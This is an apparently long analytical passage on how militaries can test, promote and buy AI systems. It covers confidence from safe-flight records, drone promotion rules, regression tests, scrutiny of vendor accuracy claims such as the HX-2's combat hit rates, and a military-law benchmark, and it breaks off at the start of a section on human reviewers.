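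Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software between flights, updating it overnight and flying it the next morning. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes this speed to the aircraft's safety trip system, which takes control from the experimental software when the aircraft exceeds set limits. Because the trip system did not have to change each time the learned pilot did, evidence that the trip system works could accumulate across flights.

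The evidence for the learned pilot could not grow in the same way. Even if a single unchanged version had flown 21 times without a dangerous failure, that would show only that fewer than about 13% of flights have one. The final version flew fewer than 21 times. Each flight included several manoeuvres, which adds some evidence, but manoeuvres by the same software on the same day are not independent trials. Edwards describes the dogfights as proof that non-deterministic AI can be used safely in aerospace. That is fair for flights with two pilots and a trip system, but the dogfights don't show how often the software would fail without them.

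In September 2024, engineers used the same aircraft to test a system that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within safe limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the system passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits. A human was flying, so the trial tested the safety system but not a learned pilot. By the same calculation as before, 14 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%.

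These flights were far from a test of combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A work did not include real-world sensors, contested environments, non-cooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air combat. DARPA planned to study several of these in a later programme, in which the software controls more than one aircraft and has incomplete information. A force that went straight from the 2023 dogfights to combat would introduce all of these changes at once, and if the software then failed, the cause would be hard to find.

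### Sorting secret documents

Office work seems a safer place to begin. In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a trial of ACME, a set of Air Force AI tools that help decide how information should be classified. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that a small-scale deployment is to begin within six months. If it succeeds, the system will become the single reference for all the department's original classification decisions, which specially authorised officials now make.

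Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that the vast majority of information may not be sensitive enough for a misclassification to matter much. But nobody can take back a released secret once an enemy has copied it. If the system wrongly cleared one page in 10,000, it would release 14,000 secret pages from the backlog. Wallin also warned that an adversary can combine several harmless-looking documents to work out a secret. A test that scores each document separately would miss this error.

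In a shadow test of ACME, independent experts would have to review a sample of documents again, because a program that agreed perfectly with officials' past decisions would repeat their mistakes. The Air Force said in its own notice to industry that the present process has high error rates and frequently classifies information too highly. To show that fewer than one document in 100,000 gets a dangerously low classification, the experts would have to check about 300,000. At five minutes each, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of work for one person. Wallin questioned whether the trial was too short.

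Success with documents would be very weak evidence about the error rate of a targeting system, even one built on the same underlying model. The inputs are different, and a crew may have seconds to correct an error, while an official can usually take days to correct a label. The Pentagon could still apply some lessons from the trial to combat systems, such as how to record outputs, switch back to an earlier version and train staff to report errors. If the model did badly at reading documents, an intelligence unit would also have a good reason not to rely on it for summaries.

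A general-purpose chatbot can also move from low-stakes to high-stakes work without any change to the software. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which cites CNN, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026 because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that the analyst then used AI again to turn the wrong answer into a standard intelligence report, and that military aircraft were in the air before the operation ended. Permission to use such a tool should therefore specify the task. An analyst might be allowed to use it for drafting but need separate approval, based on separate trials, before using its answers to support a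 military operation.

### Confidence from past safe operation

A long run without accidents in one stage is some evidence about the next. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that someone who knows only that a system has run safely for some period can give it no better than even odds of doing so for the same length of time again. Engineers usually also know how the system works and how it did in earlier tests.

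Ordinary Bayesian inference can use this knowledge, but it requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify so many numbers. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two and assumes the worst about the rest. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini used it in 2022 to work out how much a self-driving car's safe operation justifies using it more widely. A simple version for software that lands drones works as follows.

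1. From the design and earlier tests, engineers judge that there is a probability θ that the software has no fault that can cause a crash. Suppose θ is 90%.
2. They assume nothing about the crash rate p in the remaining 10% of cases.
3. The drone makes n landings without a crash.
4. They calculate the chance of a crash in the next n landings for every possible p, and keep the highest result.

Let u = (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the chance that faulty software would get through the first n landings. The probability of a crash in the next n is then

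(1 − θ)(u − u²) / (θ + (1 − θ)u)

If p is very high, faulty software would almost certainly have crashed the drone already. If p is very low, it will probably get through the next n landings too. The greatest danger lies in between, and setting the derivative to zero gives the worst case:

(1 − √θ) / (1 + √θ)

For θ = 90%, this is 2.6%. The figure doesn't depend on the number of landings, so 50 safe landings justify as much confidence in the next 50 as 1,000 do in the next 1,000.

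| Initial confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Highest chance of a crash in the first n landings | Highest chance in the next n, after n safe ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.25% |

These figures support gradual expansion. The first stage is the most dangerous, because nothing yet limits the crash rate of faulty software, so it should take place over empty ground. Larger steps also increase the risk. If the engineers follow n safe landings with ten times as many, the highest chance of a crash in that stage rises from 2.6% to 7.3%.

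The first row shows the method's main limit, which is that safe operation can increase the confidence engineers already have but can't replace it. The starting figure is also hard to justify for a learned component, which almost certainly makes some errors. Engineers can instead start with 90% confidence that the crash rate is below, say, one in a million, which adds roughly one in a million to the risk of each landing. This claim would be easier to defend for a learned component with a runtime monitor than for the component alone.

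The calculation also assumes that the next landings resemble the earlier ones. A thousand landings on a runway don't provide the same kind of evidence about landing on a ship's deck in a storm. When conditions change, engineers have to reassess their confidence before the first landing in the new conditions, although the old record can inform that judgement.

Military organisations often ignore old evidence. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, gives the example of a model that predicts wear on Air Force engines and that the Navy would like to adapt for ship turbines. The Navy's testers would not even have to read the Air Force's results. They would be right to run their own trials, because a ship's turbine works under different conditions. But if the Air Force's evidence justified more initial confidence, the Navy could begin with a longer first stage.

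### A promotion rule for landing drones

People under pressure can find reasons to promote a promising system early, so the conditions for promotion should be written down before the trials begin. The hypothetical rule below is for a drone that lands on empty airstrips while a remote pilot watches. The air force wants to withdraw the pilot and can tolerate a crash in 0.2% of landings.

1. The evidence covers one version of the software on one type of drone, in daylight and in winds below 10 metres per second. Permission to land without a remote pilot has the same limits.
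2. The drone gets this permission after 1,497 landings without a failure, including at least 299 in winds above 7 metres per second. If the remote pilot takes over, testers replay the landing in a simulator and count a failure if the drone would have crashed.
3. After promotion, the permission ends if there are two crashes in a block of 500 landings or five hard landings in a block of 100.
4. The drones then go back to the last version that passed, with the limits that applied to it. Engineers keep that version ready to install and regularly practise the change.
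5. A repaired version starts again from zero. After three failed attempts, the programme returns to simulation.
6. An officer who isn't responsible for the schedule makes the decision.

The figure of 1,497 landings comes from the 3/p rule, and the 299 landings in stronger winds show a failure rate below 1% in those conditions. Counting takeovers as failures means that most failures during the trial do little damage, because the remote pilot prevents the crash. The results depend partly on the simulator, so testers should also check its predictions against real hard landings.

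Hard landings are useful for the stopping rule because they are more common than crashes and may give an earlier warning. If 1% of landings are normally hard, the rule would stop the drones needlessly about once in 300 blocks. If a worn sensor raised the rate to 5%, each block of 100 would have a 56% chance of revealing the problem. The limit for crashes is looser. At a true crash rate of 0.05%, fewer than 3% of blocks would contain two crashes, compared with 26% of blocks at the tolerated rate of 0.2%.

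Without a limit on attempts, a team could keep restarting the count until a bad version passed by chance. Software with a crash rate of exactly 0.2% has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, so a limit of three attempts keeps its overall chance of passing to about 14%.

The promotion test would also often fail good software. A version that crashes once in 2,000 landings, a quarter of the allowed rate, would pass only 47% of the time. The air force could instead allow up to two failures in about 3,150 landings. A version that crashes at the allowed rate would still have only a 5% chance of passing, but the good version's chance would rise to 79%. This test requires about twice as many landings, which is acceptable while a remote pilot can prevent most crashes.

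A stopping rule works only if someone keeps monitoring the system. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects in 2026, and three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

### When the model changes

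Every update weakens the evidence from earlier trials, because the trials tested the old version. Engineers don't have to discard that evidence completely. If both versions process the same inputs, the new one can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree. Therefore

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of cases in which the versions disagree

Suppose earlier tests showed that a vehicle detector makes errors on fewer than 1% of images. Engineers then run the old and new versions in shadow mode on the same 100,000 recent images, and the two disagree on 200, or 0.2%. The new version's error rate on such images is therefore below about 1.2%, the sum of the two percentages. If the versions had disagreed on 5,000 images, the limit would be 6%, and the earlier tests would be much less useful for judging the new version.

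If two versions of an image classifier give the same answer on 99,800 of 100,000 images, analysts need to label only the other 200 to find out which version is better. If the new version is right on 140 of them, the old one on 40 and neither on 20, the new version makes 100 fewer errors, so its error rate is 0.1 percentage points lower. This method doesn't work for a complete flight controller, because one different command changes what happens afterwards. The method also assumes that the old error rate still applies to current conditions.

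In a regression test, every new version has to process a fixed set of cases with known answers before release. The overall score can hide new faults. For example, suppose the old detector gets 9,600 of 10,000 images right and the new one gets 9,700. The new version might have corrected 250 errors and made 150 new ones. If 60 of the new errors are ambulances labelled as military trucks, the air force should not release it, even though it is more accurate overall. Something similar happened in Shaya's radar experiments, where extra training images made the network worse at recognising some vehicles.

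The test should include a list of critical cases that every updated version must get right, and testers should add a case after each serious failure in the field. If the system is a language model that picks words partly at random, testers also have to run each case many times. If the model makes a mistake in one run out of ten, a single run will miss it 90% of the time, but 29 runs have a 95% chance of revealing it.

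Fixed tests also become less reliable over time, because developers who see the results after every version will gradually choose changes that suit those particular images, even if they never train on them. Testers can keep some of the images secret and replace others each year. But a force that has to field new models within 30 days of their public release, as the Pentagon has ordered, has time for regression tests but not for months of repeated field trials. It should therefore return the system to shadow mode or advisory use if the new version disagrees with the old one too often.

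### Did generative AI skip the middle levels?

The US armed forces already rate the maturity of new technology on a scale of nine technology readiness levels, an idea NASA proposed in the 1970s. Levels 1 to 3 cover basic research and proof of concept. At levels 4 to 6, engineers test components and prototypes, first in a laboratory and then in a relevant environment. Levels 7 to 9 range from a prototype in its intended environment to a system that has worked on real missions.

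Cummings (2021) emphasises the step from level 6, a demonstration in a "relevant" environment, to level 7, which requires a "realistic" one. She cites a review by US government auditors of military technologies that were at level 6 although their developers had claimed level 7. In those programmes, 60% of the cost growth came after production began. By her standard, the X-62A dogfights fit level 6 best, because they used a real aircraft and a live opponent but left out much of what makes combat difficult.

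The scale works poorly for learned components. Cummings observes that its definitions never mention software, and people can wrongly give a whole system the level of its oldest part. Versions of the Boeing 737 had flown for more than 50 years when Boeing added new control software to the 737 MAX, and Cummings puts that software at about level 5 or 6. A model's level can also fall. A tank detector that has worked on real missions in the desert may be only at level 6 in snow, and retraining may lower its level everywhere. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes an adapted scale for military AI, and Carchidi wants a US government working group to consider separate levels for autonomous civilian systems.

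Cummings uses the levels to argue for keeping generative AI out of weapon control. Modern military drones had 30 years of research and development before the Predator entered service in 1995. Self-driving cars had four years of military development and six of commercial development before their first limited service. Generative AI had no military development, and she counts six years from its start in 2014 to GPT-3 in 2020. She concludes that it spent too little time at levels 4 to 6, where developers would have learned when and why it fails. She would lift her proposed ban only once researchers can predict the technology's fabrications and developers have access to realistic test ranges.

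The comparison of years is the weakest part of this argument. She dates generative AI from a 2014 paper on a method for generating images, but language models didn't originate there. Researchers published a neural language model in 2003, and counting from then would give 17 years. Time is also a poor measure of testing. Chatbots have answered far more questions than drones have flown missions, and each answer could reveal a fault. But most of those questions had nothing to do with weapons, and nobody checked most of the answers, so they can't replace trials of a particular military task.

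Cummings proposes a prohibition but also gives the best argument against it, which is that learned systems can't mature without exposure to the real world. She again cites false detections by self-driving cars as an example. She says generative AI is too unreliable to use in weapons without close supervision, but admits that simulation alone probably can't make it reliable. To address this, she recommends physical test ranges and a national research programme on fabrication. Shadow mode would also help, and it seems compatible with her prohibition because nobody acts on the outputs.

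A second reply is that her condition is too strict. Airlines rely on engines without being able to predict which one will fail next, because they know how rarely engines fail and how to fly after a failure. A language model could similarly be safe enough for a task if its measured error rate were low and something caught the remaining errors. This is plausible for a transport plan that a checker can test. It is much harder to achieve when choosing targets, because an enemy can change the inputs and no simple checker can identify civilians.

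Cummings took a less absolute position in a later paper, published in February 2026. She still called generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, but wrote that a ban on AI in weapons would be impractical because household devices and commercial aircraft use the same technology. She asked instead for strict testing and governance, with shared test ranges and common procedures. That is easier to enforce than a ban on a type of software, since an inspector can ask for test results without deciding what counts as generative AI.

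Some people in the industry propose a narrower safeguard, which is to offer models only through the cloud. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes the argument that this can keep a company's models out of weapons, because an autonomous weapon has to run its software on board. Even if it does, a military may still use a cloud model to help decide where to send a weapon. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Cummings's 2025 proposal would cover such a use if the model's output influenced which targets the force attacked.

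A force that wants to use a language model this way could first test it on target files from earlier campaigns where investigators have since established who was present. The model must not have seen those findings, and the files should include places that commanders decided not to attack, because otherwise the test could not measure how often the model recommends a strike on civilians. If it made no serious mistakes in 299 independent cases, the force could claim an error rate below 1% for files of that kind. At 1,000 recommendations a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost ten serious mistakes a day, so the result would justify a longer trial in shadow mode but not permission to select targets.

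## How can a buyer check a vendor's claims?

A buyer can check a vendor's claims most reliably by running its own tests, on data the vendor has never seen and in the conditions where soldiers will use the system. But a buyer usually has to draw up a shortlist before it can run such tests, when most of its figures come from vendors. It can still learn a lot by asking how a vendor arrived at a figure.

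### "98% accurate" on 200 images

Suppose a company offers an air force a program that decides whether an aerial photograph contains a tank. The company advertises it as "98% accurate" because it got four of 200 test images wrong. By the interval method described earlier, its true accuracy on similar images could be anywhere from about 95% to 99.5%. At 95%, it would make ten times as many errors as at 99.5%.

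The air force should then ask how many of the images contained tanks. If 196 did, a program that always answered "tank" would also score 98%. The test is more informative if 100 did and the program missed two tanks and raised two false alarms, but tanks will be much rarer on real flights. If one photograph in 100 contains a tank, a 2% false-alarm rate means that only about a third of alarms are correct. That share could be as high as 80% or as low as 12%, because two false alarms in 100 images without tanks are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 7%.

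It also matters who chose the images. Employees who picked them by hand may have left out blurred photographs and tanks under camouflage nets. If ten of the 200 images showed fog and the program got all ten right, its error rate in fog could still be as high as 26%. If none showed snow, the test gives no evidence of how well the program works in it.

Some test images may be near-copies of training images. A drone's camera records the same tank many times in a few seconds, and an engineer who divides the frames at random will put some in the training set and others in the test set. If 120 of the 200 test images had near-copies in the training set and the program got all 120 right, its four errors came from the other 80. Its accuracy on new images would then be about 95%, with an interval from 88% to 99%.

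The company may also have trained 20 versions and advertised the best one. If each version is really 95% accurate, each has a 2.6% chance of making four errors or fewer on 200 images. If their errors are unrelated, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the 20 will do so. Versions of one program tend to fail on the same images, which lowers that chance. But the version with the best score will still usually do worse on new images.

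Finally, the air force needs to compare the program with a simpler method and with a trained analyst. For example, a rule that reports a tank whenever a warm object is longer than six metres might get 96% of the same images right. Suppose the program was right on six images that the rule got wrong, and the rule was right on two that the program got wrong. If the program and the rule were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would still occur 29% of the time, so the test wouldn't show that the program is better than a rule an engineer could write in an afternoon. A trained analyst should label the same images too. If the analyst scores 99%, the program may still be useful because it may be much faster, but the air force would be paying for speed rather than accuracy.

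### Leakage and convenient measures

The near-copies are an example of data leakage, in which a model gets information about the test cases during training that it should not have. Leakage is common even among researchers with nothing to sell. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University collected reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together had found leakage in 294 papers.

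Kapoor and Narayanan then examined attempts to predict civil wars. Several papers had reported that complex models did much better than logistic regression, the kind of formula that the radar classifier uses. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the advantage almost disappeared. In one case, the researchers had filled in missing values before they separated the training data from the test data, so the filled-in values contained hints about the test answers. Kapoor and Narayanan could find this error because they had the data and the code, which a buyer with only a brochure does not have.

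Even without leakage, a company can mislead buyers by choosing the measure after seeing the results. Suppose a radar program examines 10,000 scans, of which 100 contain a small drone, ten from each of ten flights. The program finds the drone in 70 of those scans, including at least one from every flight, and raises 30 false alarms.

| What the company reports | Figure |
|---|---|
| Flights detected at least once | 100% |
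| Scans labelled correctly | 99.4% |
| Scans with a drone in which the program found it | 70% |
| Alarms that were correct | 70% |

All four figures are true. The 100% would be useful if the program found each drone early, but the program would also score 100% if it found some drones only when they were overhead.

*Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) uses the term probability hacking for adjusting data or measures to get a good score. It describes two invented purchases of counter-drone radar software. In one, a start-up wins a tender with the best scores in both urban and rural areas, but it has trained and tested its model only on fixed-wing drones. Attackers then bring a rotor drone to a public event, and the radar misses it.

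In the other story, an armed force asks for a model with at least 85% accuracy and receives one with that score. The manufacturer trained the model only on data from clear, dry weather, and an employee adjusted the data until the score was high enough. When the buyers later ask how the model was developed, the manufacturer refuses to tell them, citing trade secrets. A hailstorm sets off the defences too early, and the base is destroyed before anyone can reload. These stories illustrate possible failures but aren't evidence of how common they are.

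Janssens and Middeldorp want vendors to register their research design in advance, including the data they will use, and to record any later updates. This would make it much harder to pick a measure afterwards. Registration would help with the missing rotor drones only if somebody read the plan and noticed the gap. They also write that probability hacking is very difficult or even impossible to discover. This is too pessimistic, because the buyers could have tested the radar in bad weather and against both types of drone. A poor score would have warned them even if they never found out who had altered the data.

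Companies can be similarly selective about demonstrations. A drone that hits half the time has a 97% chance of at least one hit in five attempts, so a company can film all five and show only a hit. Verbruggen (2020), in *AI & Military Procurement*, also warns of products marketed as autonomous that people actually operate, and of developers who simplify the surroundings until the machine works. A buyer at a demonstration should therefore ask how many attempts came before it, who is controlling what, and whether the company's staff are allowed to move the targets.

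### The HX-2 in trials and in Ukraine

The German company Helsing makes the HX-2, a drone that searches for a target and destroys it by flying into it. Helsing (2026) said that the drone had hit rates at or very close to 100% in military tests in Germany, the United Kingdom and Kenya. *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* (Kohanets and Frolova) reports that Germany's top general, Carsten Breuer, put the hit rate above 90% in recent tests.

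The HX-2 did much worse on the front line, where it reached its target in five of 14 missions, according to internal figures from the German defence ministry. ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026) reprints the POLITICO article that described these figures. The drones did better in a later US Army exercise in Lithuania, where 17 of them made 15 successful attacks and two near-misses, according to an Axios report that UNITED24 Media relayed in June 2026.

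| Setting | Hits | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cited by Helsing | At or near 100% | Unknown without the number of launches |
| Ukraine | 5 of 14 (36%) | 13% to 65% |
| Exercise in Lithuania | 15 of 17 (88%) | 64% to 99% |

Helsing replied that too few drones had flown in Ukraine to assess their performance there reliably, and that lower hit rates in combat are not unusual. Helsing is right that 14 missions can't establish the hit rate precisely. But if the true rate on those missions had been 90%, the chance of five or fewer hits would have been about 1 in 800,000. This calculation assumes the missions were independent, which may be wrong because one faulty batch could have caused several of the misses. Even so, the result is strong evidence that the hit rates from the test ranges did not carry over to those missions.

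The reasons for the failures matter to a buyer as much as their number. According to the ministry's figures, most came from technical problems, such as unstable video and difficulty acquiring targets, rather than Russian countermeasures. Engineers may have fixed these problems since then, which would fit the result from Lithuania, but that result came from an exercise, which is easier than combat. The documents don't specify whether Germany is buying the same version that flew in Ukraine, and Helsing declined to discuss differences between versions, citing confidentiality clauses.

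Kyiv Post, citing Bloomberg, reported that a presentation described problems with the drone, including frequent failures at take-off. Helsing rejected many of the findings, and a spokeswoman for the German ministry said that its management had not reviewed or approved the presentation. Helsing also says that the Ukrainian unit that tested the HX-2 asked for over 1,000 more. Both that request and the 36% figure could be accurate, since a drone that hits about one target in three can be worth having if it is cheap enough.

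Some claims are too broad for any trial to confirm. Janes quotes a company's claim that onboard AI makes its drone "immune to electronic warfare". A buyer could replace this with a testable claim, such as "hits at least 80% of stationary vehicles while a specified jammer operates five kilometres away".

### Two misses in Kenya

Stark, another German start-up, took its Virtus attack drone to a British Army exercise in Kenya in October 2025. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a 'feature, not a bug' for Stark* reports that the company launched two and both missed by a wide margin. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Financial Times, describes the exercise as one of two failed trials in front of British and German evaluators.

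In Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*, Stark replied that the exercises were experimental and that it had flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya. The accounts may differ over what counts as a mission or a success. A drone that takes off, follows its route and sends back video has flown successfully, but soldiers who need it to destroy a tank would count only hits. A contract should therefore define success before the first launch. Two misses are also weak evidence, because they are compatible with a hit rate of up to 78%.

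People in the industry, including Stark's competitors, told Resilience Media that failures are a normal part of development. This is a good reason to accept failures on a test range, where they do the least harm, but a poor excuse for advertising a product as ready before it has passed. One investor made the same distinction, saying that "fake it till you make it" can be quite dangerous in defence.

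### A fast prototype without activity logs

A successful demonstration can also leave out what matters most. In 2025 the American company Anduril led work on a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a US Army network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports that Anduril boasted of having the prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract. The company later described a live-fire exercise in which soldiers fired 26 artillery missions. By its account, the crew with the new system fired within seconds, while a crew with older equipment struggled with delays.

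In an internal memo of 5 September 2025, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype described security problems that the firing exercise could not have revealed. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that needed assessment. The official wrote that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk".

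Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir, one of its partners, said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. The Army also said it had identified and resolved the risks (Collins, 2025). By August 2026, every application had to go through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers used it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

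The memo was about security, so it neither supports nor contradicts Anduril's figures on speed. But missing logs also make accuracy harder to check. If a unit shells the wrong building and nobody recorded what the software displayed, investigators can't tell whether the software was wrong or an officer misread it.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that Congress considered withholding half of NGC2's development money until it had proof that the system worked. The Army later chose Anduril to lead NGC2's common data layer under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. DefenseScoop (2026) found that soldiers in the field generally considered the system's location tracking and some of its AI applications useful.

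### GAO's review of 13 purchases

Government buyers often lack the contract terms they need to ask such questions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by US government auditors, examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies, including the Pentagon, along with 44 related contracts and agreements. The auditors chose the cases for variety, so the findings don't show how common each problem is.

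Project Maven, the image-recognition programme, began without well-defined requirements because the Pentagon wanted the technology quickly. Officials found that they could not hold vendors accountable for the work delivered each week. Officials have since added measures of model performance to contracts, and they use small contracts to test several vendors' products before committing to a large one.

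To meet a deadline, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), a civilian agency, bought a planning tool through an existing contract and could not require the vendor to test it afterward. FEMA staff also noticed that a program for assessing disaster damage confused different types of dwellings, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record for other staff, and FEMA extended its use of the vendor for another 12 months.

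None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases. An army that buys a detector could therefore repeat a mistake another agency has already made. GAO recommended that all four start collecting lessons, including good contract clauses, and all agreed.

Every agency GAO spoke to also lacked technical experts. Verbruggen argued in 2020 that armed forces should recruit such experts so they could act as "smart buyers". Without such experts, an agency may not know what to test or which offer is better. Independent testers are in short supply too, as the Pentagon cut its test office in 2025.

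### A test the vendor can't prepare for

An army that wanted to buy the tank detector could avoid most of these problems with the following procedure.

1. Before it invites offers, the army writes down the task, the conditions, the measure of success and the pass mark. It also decides which simple rule the product has to beat, and asks trained analysts to do the same task.
2. A team with no stake in the purchase collects new images with the army's own cameras. It takes them after the vendor has delivered its final version, so they can't be in the training data.
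3. The vendor installs the program on a government computer with no outside connection. The team runs the test and tells the vendor the scores, but keeps the images.
4. The team reports missed tanks and false alarms separately for each situation, such as fog or snow, with the number of images in each.
5. Soldiers try the program in exercises and shadow mode. It logs each input, output, confidence level and software version, along with what the soldier did next.
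6. The vendor gives 30 days' notice of every update, and keeps the old version available until the new one has passed.
7. The army pays part of the price on delivery, part after the test and the rest after a year of monitored use.

According to GAO, the White House budget office similarly advises federal agencies to run independent evaluations on data that the vendor can't access and that resembles the data in actual use as closely as possible.

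The test also has to be large enough to be fair to the vendor. Suppose the army needs more than 95% accuracy and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a program that is only 95% accurate. With 200 images, it can allow four errors, and a program that is 98% accurate would fail 37% of the time. With 1,000 images, it can allow 38 errors, and the same program would almost certainly pass. If two analysts each spent two minutes on every image, labelling 1,000 images would take about 67 hours of work, which would cost very little compared with most weapons programmes.

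As with the drone landings described earlier, the army should limit how many times a vendor can try to pass, and it should use new images each time.

Payment terms can also reward the wrong improvements. In the invented test described earlier, a detector identified 98% of vehicles on clear days but only 40% in fog at dawn, and its overall accuracy was 96%. Raising the clear-day figure to 99% would add 0.7 percentage points to the average, because 7,000 of the 10,000 vehicles appeared on clear days. Raising the fog figure from 40% to 90% would add only 0.5 points. A vendor paid more for a higher average would therefore have reason to focus on clear days. The contract should instead set a minimum accuracy for each situation that matters, and offer no bonus for the average until the detector meets every minimum.

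Germany's drone contracts have a similar structure. Defense News (2026) reports that lawmakers approved €268 million each for the HX-2 and the Virtus, with options worth another €1 billion each if the drones prove mature and parliament agrees. The government can cancel if a manufacturer fails the qualification tests. According to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026), firm orders so far cover only the munitions for those tests.

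Both drones then passed live-fire trials, Höller (2026) reported in November in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*. UA.News' *German attack drones pass live-fire tests* adds that the procurement agency published neither the number of launches nor the success rate. The trials covered the last part of an attack, from the approach to the explosion. They did not test how well the software finds targets and proposes them to the operator, a step in which it could mistake a civilian truck for a tank.

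American buyers already have a model for stronger documentation clauses. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates that require vendors of language models to supply documentation. According to The Vanguard USA, the underlying White House rules make compliance a condition of payment and let agencies end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. The clauses are meant to enforce the administration's rules on truthfulness and political neutrality, and the White House rules don't apply to national security systems. But the Pentagon could use the same kind of clause to require error rates for each situation.

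### Trade secrets and classified images

Vendors have some good reasons to limit access. A rival could copy a model if it got the parameters or training data. Other customers may have forbidden the vendor to discuss their versions. An enemy who learned that a detector fails in fog would move in fog, so even an honest vendor shouldn't publish every result.

Secrecy doesn't prevent a sealed test, because only the scores leave the room. The vendor doesn't have to reveal how the program works, and the army doesn't have to show the vendor classified images. The army can show the results for each situation to the commanders who will use the product and the lawmakers who fund it, while keeping them secret from the public.

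A sealed test is less useful for predicting failures in untested conditions. To predict those, the buyer needs to know what the training data contained. The vendor could let a cleared examiner inspect the data at the vendor's offices and report only the gaps, for example that 2% of the images show snow and none show drones with rotors. A vendor that refuses this too may still have a good product, but the buyer should then use it only in conditions the buyer has tested.

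Buyers have to ask for these rights before they sign, while the vendor still wants the contract. The buyers in the invented radar purchase asked after signing. In a real case, FEMA did not obtain certain data rights at the start and so could not share a program's results with state and federal partners. Rights can also be expensive. GAO reports that the US Army rejected an offer of targeting software for its new combat vehicles at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet.

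Strict terms also slow down a purchase, and small companies may find them harder to meet than large ones. A force at war may reasonably buy a few hundred drones after a short trial and learn from their use. Urgency justifies a small first order better than it justifies accepting the vendor's advertised figures.

### ARMOR 2025, a quiz on military law

Buyers of language models can also use ready-made tests such as *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which has 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations. Claude, GPT and Gemini models wrote the questions from the official texts, and people then checked them. Each question has three options, so a model that guessed would score about 33%.

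| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o | 95.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 94.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 93.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.1% |

With 519 questions, a difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. The list contains none of the strongest models of late 2026, so buyers can't use it to choose a model now. Johns and colleagues also counted refusals as failures, because a model that declines to answer leaves an officer without help. The highest refusal rate was 1.7%. An officer can see that a model has refused but may not notice a wrong answer.

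One published question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and is expected to bring a significant military advantage. The correct option is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive compared with the advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose this option without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which the commander has to decide. The question also gives the number of civilians, which somebody has to estimate from incomplete reports in a real attack.

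The wording may give some answers away as well. In all three example questions that Johns and colleagues print, the correct option is the longest. This is weak evidence, because it would happen by chance about once in 27 times. But a buyer with the full set could check in minutes how a program would score by always picking the longest option. If it scored 70%, a model's score of 95% would be much less impressive.

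Johns and colleagues suggest that procurement officers use the benchmark to screen models before connecting them to secure networks. Officers could reasonably reject a model that gets a fifth of the answers wrong. But a high score is weak evidence that a model will apply the law, and Johns and colleagues warn against taking it to mean that the model is ready for autonomous use. The test leaves out uncertain sensors, deliberate deception and plans with many steps. A more realistic test would give the model a pile of raw reports, with a field hospital mentioned on the ninth page, and count how often it still recommended a strike.

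## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Even a system that passes a good test before purchase will make mistakes in use, and most guidelines rely on a person to catch them. Reviewers can catch these mistakes if they have information the system didn't use, enough time to check its output and the authority to reject it. Without these, they tend to approve whatever the software proposes. Reviewers also reject some correct outputs.

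### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. The table compares three hypothetical reviewers.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets caught | Right targets rejected | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
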